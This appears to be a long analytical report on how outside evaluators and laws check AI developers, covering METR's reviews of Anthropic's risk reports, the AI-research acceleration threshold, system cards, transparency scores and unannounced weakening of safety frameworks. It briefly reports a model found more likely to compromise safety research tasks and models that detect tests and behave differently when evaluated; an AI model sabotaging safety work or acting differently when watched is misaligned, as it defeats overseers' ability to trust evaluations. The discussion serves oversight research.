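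The later reviews came with visible changes to the text. In March 2026, METR published two opinions on Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one on the February 11 version and one on a revision METR received on March 3 (METR, 2026). METR expected the public version to follow the revision in content and said it would publish another review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

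The same thing happened with a broader Anthropic report dated February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from AI automating its research. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found the section didn't adequately support this conclusion, along with an updated review that accounted for the changes Anthropic was expected to make.

METR accepted the conclusion, but even in the updated review it found weaknesses in the argument. Part of the evidence was a survey, and METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. For example, showing that an AI can't replace any researcher doesn't rule out the danger that it could let each one do the work of three.

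These reviews changed documents, the lowest step of the ladder, as expected given that METR was reviewing documents. The change could still be useful, because if Anthropic relies on an argument to decide that a model is safe to use, a gap in the argument weakens the decision. The company can fill the gap with new evidence, or it can soften the wording and carry on as before. Readers may be able to tell which it did, because METR published both versions of its opinion and an appendix on the differences.

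METR has also reviewed a report without a dispute over publication. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of part of the company's next report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. This is mildly reassuring, though it would be more so if the public could be sure of hearing about a review that a developer had vetoed.

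### How Anthropic came to announce that it had met its threshold

The most closely documented case concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is responsible, and not just a larger supply of computers.

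Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. It ran to 186 pages, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before. Anthropic's best tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further improvement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic wrote that research was significantly faster as a result, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

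METR could read the private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

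The public sentence was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but it would also have fitted a figure of 1.2. A reader who guessed 1.2 would have badly misjudged how close the company was to its own limit, and in that sense the August report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

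METR published that criticism on November 5, the same day as its own estimate of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. In the main public measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of an AI capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

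Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR settled on about twice the earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The threshold was exactly two, near the middle of these ranges, so whether Anthropic had crossed it was partly a matter of judgement.

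Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it announced its position on the threshold in documents for investors.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 | METR's team starts work at Anthropic |
| August 14 | Anthropic reports that research is faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September 23 | METR records its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 |
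| October 29 | METR's team finishes |
| November 2 | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its estimate and its criticism of the August report |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases a system card stating that Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two entries, which look contradictory, could both be true because one was about a single model and the other was about where the company expected its research to go. Anthropic said its decision rested on its general pace of progress and on the models it expected to build, not on how its existing models had performed. METR (2026) had reached a compatible view of Mythos 5.2 in September. It thought the model was a substantial step forward on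 tasks with checkable answers, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

On the ladder, the announcement is a change to a document. It could lead to further changes, since reaching a threshold in a safety framework is supposed to trigger precautions. The November 2 filing hinted at what these might be. According to Yang's Chinese article *Anthropic May Soon Reach the Threshold for AI-Accelerated Research* (2026), Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, and was considering a policy change to keep humans in control. A new rule about who must approve Claude's research would be a change of procedure. If engineers then limited what Claude could do on its own, that would also be a change to the system.

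### Whether METR's review caused the announcement

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that METR's report led Anthropic to change its wording. Anthropic said "may imminently meet" on November 2 and "have met" eight days later, and METR's report came out in between. AP (2026) reported the estimate the day it was released. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. After that, Anthropic would have had difficulty defending the word "imminently".

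However, METR's influence could have started well before November 5. Its team had spent weeks talking to Anthropic's researchers, and the company had to read METR's text to redact it. Anthropic may therefore have known METR's conclusion when it wrote the first filing. As in the Indonesian road experiment, comparing the weeks just before and after November 5 could miss much of the effect.

Other explanations don't involve METR. Anthropic's own figures were already rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in late September, while the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and he found METR's result unsurprising for that reason. A company about to sell shares can also face lawsuits if it misleads investors about a serious risk, so Anthropic's lawyers may have pressed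 for a clear statement regardless of METR's view.

The most likely explanation may be that Anthropic would soon have reached the threshold by its own numbers, and that METR made it harder to put off saying so, but this is a guess. Dated drafts of the decision would be much better evidence, as would an explanation from Anthropic of what it learned from METR.

Even if METR did cause the announcement, it wouldn't count as a company response under the Belfer Center definition, because it wasn't a specific mitigation and Anthropic gave its own expectations as the reason for it. An evaluator's largest effect on a company could be to change what managers believe or are willing to admit, and a count of credited repairs wouldn't include that effect.

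### Asking developers for a reply

A published reply would remove some of this guesswork. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a developer could state which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible for each and by when, and then report its progress. Evaluators could recommend a period for repairs, then return to assess them. The Belfer Center team compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and reached a similar conclusion. It wants formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

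A developer can reply to a report without revealing a weakness. "Fixed, details withheld" would be enough to distinguish a private repair from silence, and an evaluator who knew the details could check the claim. A developer could also say that it disputes the finding, or that it accepts the risk and will leave the model as it is. Either answer would give critics a definite position to challenge. In November, Anthropic could have said in such a reply whether it accepted "roughly two" as the better description of its August figures.

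As with the replies that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from online platforms, a company could break its promise, but a published deadline would let anyone see that it had. The extra work doesn't look excessive, because the 179 significant findings appeared over three and a half years and all the developers together would have had to write about four replies a month.

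## What safety documents say as they grow and are revised

Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, yet its readers couldn't tell whether AI had sped up the company's research by a factor of 1.2 or 1.97. Documentation inflation happens when safety documents keep growing but outsiders can't check much more than before. Page counts alone aren't enough to show this, because the extra pages may describe new tests. Developers also revise their documents, and may have removed a promise that an outsider relied on last year.

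### What fills 319 pages

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had about 120 pages. Its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had 319, according to the online review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The contents list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the first page of each chapter, so readers can work out how many pages each one takes up.

| Subject | Pages |
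|---|---|
| Alignment | 119 |
| General abilities, such as coding and mathematics | 56 |
| Dangers covered by Anthropic's safety framework, such as biological weapons | 42 |
| Model welfare, or whether the model might have interests of its own | 34 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 18 |
| Hacking | 12 |
| Safety when the model works as an agent | 11 |
| Introduction, contents and appendix | 27 |

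Much of the alignment chapter describes tests. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model for signs that it knew it was misbehaving or suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They also suppressed that suspicion to see how much it had affected the results. This information is useful, and a card half as long would have had to omit some of it.

Some of the length comes from testing the same model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and goes to a few vetted partners. Testing both shows what the model can do and how much of that is available to the public through Fable.

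Extra pages are a sign of more testing if they report a test that the previous card lacked, or an old test under new conditions. The 56 pages on general abilities are probably more useful to customers than to someone worried about weapons, though coding skill is some evidence of hacking skill. Sections whose headings mention outside testers fill only about a dozen pages, which is consistent with the finding that developers do most of the testing themselves.

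Anthropic's September card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, was shorter, at "200+" pages according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. That doesn't necessarily mean less testing or less to read, since some of the material may have moved to the 186-page risk report published two weeks earlier. These page counts cover only one developer, so they can't establish an industry trend.

A long card can make bad news easier to miss. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding in the card, but Simula's researchers complain that it did so quietly, beneath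 a reassuring headline. The two-page executive summary omits the finding, though Anthropic does acknowledge there that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, another decline on Simula's list. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

Outsiders also can't reproduce several of the card's best benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's own testing software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors did about how its models compare with other companies' models and about contamination, which means that a model saw test answers during training. But Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

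### Biology tests that readers can't interpret

A card can describe a test at length and still omit the details a reader needs to understand the score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the reports for three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checks the description of each chemical or biological test against STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin had helped write. The checklist covers, for example, how many questions a test has, who graded the answers and how well human experts did on the test.

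The best-reported test in the Opus 4 document met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly. The best for o3 met 11 of 20, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one of the three companies, so each could have improved its report by copying the others.

The o3 report shows how much one missing detail can matter. OpenAI tested o3 on solving problems in virus laboratories, using a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. The model scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1, which could suggest that it was no more dangerous. The test's makers later ran their recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 per cent for o1. OpenAI stated which version it had used, but not how the choice might affect the result. The makers hadn't yet published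 their recommendation when the o3 report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of these. Most readers would find the comparison with experts more informative.

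None of the three companies gave a sample question, fully described how its staff had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The last omission seems the most serious, because without a stated limit a company can report almost any score and still say the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain what score would show that they had reached that point.

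Readers also can't interpret a test score well unless they know how many attempts the model had. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

Lack of space doesn't explain these gaps, since a sample question, a column of expert scores and a sentence about the number of attempts might add a page or two. Companies do have some good reasons to withhold details, because a published question can end up in the next model's training data and some questions could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues allowed for this by accepting an outside party's confirmation where a company said the details were too sensitive to publish.

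They chose these reports as some of the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. All three came out before the checklist, and later cards may have improved. But patchy reporting predates system cards. In 2024, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards, the documents that system cards build on, and found that developers had filled them in very unevenly.

### The transparency index

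The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly, covering everything from developers' training data to the effects of their products. Its researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025.

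Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. Suppose a company met 58 indicators in 2024 and the researchers made 15 of those harder the next year. If the company published the same information and failed 12 of the 15, its score would drop to 46 even though it had become no more secretive.

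The researchers also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 each. But new entrants can't explain why companies in both editions lost points. Amazon lost two, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. In 2024, companies had to submit reports written for the index, while in 2025 the researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into taking part.

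Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

On safety testing, Wan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion to Reed and colleagues. Companies report a wide range of evaluations but usually describe their methods in too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big developers want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

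The index appeared six months before the 319-page card, so it can't show whether that card gave readers more to check. On this evidence, the charge of documentation inflation seems about half right. Anthropic's longest card contains a great deal of testing, but readers of the industry's reports have often had to accept results they couldn't check.

### Counting changes that nobody announced

A safety framework contains promises, so changes to it matter more than corrections to a system card. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers change those promises without telling readers what they changed.

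Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version that could be found of the frameworks of 12 developers. Seven had published at least two versions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from these seven in detail, tracing 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement in which the company undertakes to do something, however weakly, from "we must" to "we may".

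Zhu classified each commitment in the older version as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document, and commitments found only in the newer version as added. A change counted as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, how binding it was, what the company disclosed or what happened as a result. For example, changing "will" to "may" was material, but changing a section number was not. A commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as weakened.

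The next step was to read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change was announced if a reader of the account alone would learn that this commitment had moved in this direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not what had happened to it. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two rates:

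strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose a developer makes five material changes to its framework. It announces that it will start testing for manipulation and that it will give outside testers two weeks instead of four. It also changes "will" to "may" in two rules about protecting model weights, but describes this in its changelog only as "updated rules on protecting model weights". Finally, it deletes a promise to publish test results without mentioning it. The strict rate counts the unannounced deletion and the two partly announced rule changes, so it is (1 + 2) / 5 = 60 per cent. The lenient rate counts only the deletion, so it is 1 / 5 = 20 per cent.

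Taken together, the eight revisions that came with an account did worse than this example on both rates:

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
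| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The gap between the two overall rates means that for about a third of the changes, a reader would know roughly where to look but not what to expect. Zhu left the other four revisions out of both rates because they were all xAI's, and xAI published no account of them. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

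Some important changes made the documents less specific or less binding. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that substantially sped up research compared with 2020–2024 rates, "e.g. 2x". The revised version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, though the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". METR and Anthropic could dispute 1.97 and "less than two" only because Anthropic's threshold included a number. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but version 2 made this optional, a change that none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions.

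### Which way the promises moved

Across all 12 revisions, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Excluding changes that strengthened a commitment in some respects and weakened it in others lowers the figure to 70 per cent, so Zhu's rule for handling those changes doesn't explain the result.

However, the 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments, including 57 in Meta's revision. If each counted as a strengthening, the weakened, removed and moved commitments would make up just under half of all material changes. Counting changes can't show whether a framework became weaker overall, because a new promise to test for manipulation doesn't replace a lost promise to stop training a dangerous model.

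Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, 70 per cent of the weakenings were silent or only partly announced, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. The same pattern appeared within every revision except Anthropic's first. A statistical test suggests that chance would produce a gap like this about 2 times in 100. That probably overstates the certainty, because the same few people may have written all the changes in a revision, so the changes aren't independent.

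Changelogs leave out changes that weaken a safety document more often than changes that strengthen it. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling better than oversight, since an organisation that wants to look responsible will talk about what it adds. Changelog writers may overlook changes they didn't set out to make, but oversight alone should affect both kinds of change about equally. The writers may also just be proud of the new parts, and Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of hiding changes on purpose.

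Longer explanations didn't cover many more of the changes. Developers left fewer changes unexplained when they listed more separate items, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes, while OpenAI listed 12 for 42 and had a much lower strict rate.

The surest way to disclose changes is a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions. Zhu left those five out of the totals because they had no undisclosed changes, so the totals make Anthropic's usual practice look worse than it is. But Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. In the announcement, it explained at length why it was loosening promises that had applied regardless of what competitors did, but didn't mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities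 that might require stronger safeguards.

### How far to trust the count

An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, which is a little awkward because Anthropic's own promises were among those being judged. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries, had Claude models code the commitments again without seeing the earlier answers, and re-examined every entry on which they disagreed. No other person coded the documents independently. The models' agreement shows that they could apply Zhu's rules consistently, not that the rules were right or that a human expert would have reached the same answers. Zhu, who expected to find silent changes, also wrote the rules and settled the disagreements.

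The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed materially but often disagreed on whether a change was announced or only partly announced, so the lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one. On a sample of 50 entries, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, compared with Zhu's 58, so another coder might change the headline figure by a few points without changing the conclusion.

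The strict rate also depends on how finely the text is divided. If a company splits one promise into three and mentions none of them, that counts as three silent changes instead of one. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. Nobody has yet made the same measurement for banks or drug companies, so it's hard to say whether AI developers leave changes unmentioned unusually often.

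### Whether weaker wording means weaker practice

OpenAI weakened its wording on outside access, but its outside testing doesn't seem to have shrunk. In July 2026, an expert panel ranked OpenAI first among nine companies for risk assessment, partly for its varied work with external testers, and four months later the company signed its agreements with embedded evaluators. Under the new wording, however, OpenAI can end such access without breaking a promise.

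A company may also delete a promise that it never kept, which makes the framework more accurate but leaves practice as poor as before. Or its lawyers may want vaguer wording because a law has made the promises enforceable. Zhu's figures don't support the legal explanation, though they cover too few revisions to rule it out. Weakenings made up 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments in three revisions from before California's law took effect, and 72 per cent in five later ones.

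A promise to pause development is harder to judge than a promise about a test that outsiders can see the company run, because it has no visible effect until a model reaches the danger level. Until then, outsiders can't tell from a company's behavior whether it would stop. The written promise is most of the evidence they have, so losing it matters more than losing a promise about a visible test.

Weaker wording also makes audits like those in Illinois easier to pass, because an auditor who reads only the current framework will judge the company against wording that has already been weakened. Inside the company, an engineer who wants to delay a launch has one fewer rule to cite.

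### The July study of weakened pledges

The panel that ranked OpenAI first was working on the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index is also the study behind WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a July radio item that ran on NPR stations.

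The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts". They also noted that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

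Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause commitment, and OpenAI listed its rule about rivals in its changelog. These are the best-known changes, and WBUR was wrong to describe them as companies having "quietly backed away" from safety protocols. The silent changes in Zhu's study were mostly smaller and more technical.

The index and Zhu's study rely partly on the same revisions, so their findings aren't independent. The index also depends on its panel's judgements, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members are prominent critics of the industry. It adds that only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. The grades depend on the panel's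 opinions, but anyone can check the finding about the pledges by comparing the old and new versions.

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and cited the growing number that answer it. That growth is weak evidence that practice has changed, because filling in a survey is itself paperwork.

### Promises to the White House

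In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and the protection of model weights, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had made the commitments only about five months before the cutoff.

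A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had excellent security but withheld the details because publishing them could help thieves. Others, such as Scale AI and Nvidia, had signed commitments better suited to companies whose main business is building models. With one exception, the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything about how they had met them.

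A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results even if it had made no commitments to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after such a pledge, companies report what they did for each part of it and what they wouldn't have done otherwise.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has deadlines, which the 2023 commitments lacked. But in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

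### What the law requires and who checks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can sue companies that break the law, but the law doesn't require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

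New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. That office may eventually provide the routine checking that California lacks, depending on its staff and how it uses its powers.

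The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. When they update a framework, they must include a changelog that explains how and why it changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. If the documents leave the AI Office in doubt, it can demand access to the model, which the public can't do.

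Zhu argues that a company could satisfy both California and the EU with the kind of vague account that left so many changes unexplained. A justification gives the reason for a revision, and a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements more flexible" describes how the text changed without identifying any specific promise. In the three revisions from before California's law took effect, 60 per cent of the changes were silent or only partly announced, compared with 67 per cent in the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, but they give no sign that it helped.

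Readers can't always check a changelog either. Anthropic's separate document on how it complies with these laws itemises the changes across four versions, but Anthropic has removed the first three from its website. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a document with altered text at the same web address or under the same version number. Two of those alterations were material.

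The AI Office receives every signatory's updates, so it could compare them and work out the silent revision rate without a new law. Zhu would go further and require developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline would also satisfy the duty, but readers would have to find the important changes themselves. A company that wanted to comply only on paper could hide those changes among hundreds of trivial edits.

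## How to tell a real change from a better presentation

Comparing two versions of a safety framework shows which promises the developer changed, but not whether its engineers now work differently. Several methods can help determine that, but each can fail in its own way, so a claim that passes two or three of them deserves more trust than a claim that passes only one.

### Comparing an audited company with others

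An audited company may improve simply because the whole industry is improving. Researchers can allow for this by subtracting the change at similar companies that had no audit, a method known as difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (audited after − audited before) − (unaudited after − unaudited before)

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace difference-in-differences back to the 1840s and describe it as the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Its main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the audit the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. We can't fully check this because we can't observe how the audited company would have changed without the audit. The assumption is more plausible if the two groups changed by similar amounts for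 several years before the audit.

AI audits could easily break two further assumptions. One is that the audit changed nothing before the first measurement. Indonesian officials improved their conduct once they knew auditors were coming, so researchers would need to take the first measurement before the audit is announced. The other is that the audit didn't affect the comparison group, which is false if rivals learn from it too, as Kairos apparently did from Gender Shades.

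The method works better for hiring software, which many comparable employers use, than for frontier models, which only a handful of developers make. With so few developers, one event can distort the result. If the audited company also hired a new head of safety that year, the estimated effect of the audit will include whatever she changed.

### Asking questions the company hasn't seen

A company can raise its model's score on a published test by training on the questions, sometimes by accident. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which developers have yet to refine, could reproduce whole questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for those questions, some models' scores dropped substantially and the ranking changed.

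The remedy is to keep some test questions secret. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a public part that anyone can download, a hidden part that its makers use for scoring, and a third part held in reserve. If a new model does far better on the public part than on the hidden part, it was probably trained on the public questions.

The public and hidden questions have to be equally hard, or the gap between their scores is poor evidence of whether models memorised the public ones. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the hidden ones. Memorising would have raised the public scores, so the public questions may have been harder, which could have hidden a modest amount of memorising.

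*VeRA* (2026) gets around this by making new versions of the same problems. Sixteen models scored an average of 14.2 points lower on new versions of problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. To check whether the rewriting had made the problems harder, the researchers put a comparison set through the same process. Scores on that set fell by only about one point, which leaves 13.2 points that the rewriting doesn't explain. The drop was also about twice as large for the 2024 competition as for a more recent one, which we would expect if models had seen the older problems more often.

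A safety tester could change the wording, language or cover story of dangerous requests while keeping the harm the same. But if the tester sends them through a developer's ordinary service, the developer can see them, and the tester will need new ones next year unless the developer has actually switched off its logs.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor criticises a company because its model helps with scams. A researcher measures how often the model gives unsafe answers before the audit and a year after it, and does the same for the models of similar companies that had no audit. The researcher uses both a published test and a secret one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

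| Test | Audited firm | Unaudited peers | Estimated effect of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 20% to 8% | 20% to 14% | Fall of 6 points |
| Unseen | 20% to 16% | 20% to 15% | Rise of 1 point |

On the published test, the formula gives (8 − 20) − (14 − 20) = −6, so the audit seems to have prevented six unsafe answers per hundred. On the unseen test, it gives (16 − 20) − (15 − 20) = +1, which shows no gain from the audit.

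The firm's model got safer, since its failure rate on the unseen test fell by four points. But its peers improved slightly more without an audit. Most likely, engineers fixed the model's failures on the published questions, or on very similar ones, and otherwise kept pace with the industry. It's also possible that the peers read the audit and fixed their own models, in which case the audit helped everyone and the formula didn't count that benefit.

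If each percentage came from 500 separate answers, chance alone could move either estimated change by six or seven points, so even the 6-point gain would be doubtful. With 5,000 answers, the margin shrinks to about two points. That is small enough to take the published gain seriously, but not to rule out a real benefit of about one point on the unseen test.

The comparison was simple because the firm and its peers started at the same level. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that groups which move in parallel on one scale usually don't on another. Suppose the firm had instead gone from 30 to 22 per cent on the published test, while its peers still fell from 20 to 14. The peers' fall was 6 points, or 30 per cent. If the firm would have fallen by 6 points without the audit, to 24, the audit helped by 2 points. If it would have fallen by 30 per cent, to 21, the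 audit made the result 1 point worse. A researcher should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results, or look for peers that start at a level close to the audited firm's.

### Measuring without warning

American counties had cleaner air on the days when their monitors ran than on other days. An AI developer could likewise be more careful when it knows it is being tested. An outside tester can avoid this problem by opening ordinary accounts with the AI service, sending requests at random times over several months, and saving every answer with its date and the model's version. This would show, for example, whether the developer had loosened its filters on biology questions a month after launch.

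Establishing that a fault is rare takes many requests. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, note that a single bad answer can prove a violation, but a run of good answers gives only a statistical guarantee. As a rule of thumb, if a tester sends n independent requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. A tester who gets 300 clean answers therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, and ruling out one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean answers. They also warn, writing mainly about French law, that testers without a clear right to audit may face legal action whatever they find.

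A surprise test of an AI model has an extra weakness, because the model itself may detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect laboratory tests, but a language model can learn the signs of a test during training without anyone intending it. It may then behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, or less cautiously if it treats the test as having no real consequences. Better test scores may therefore not mean better behaviour in ordinary use.

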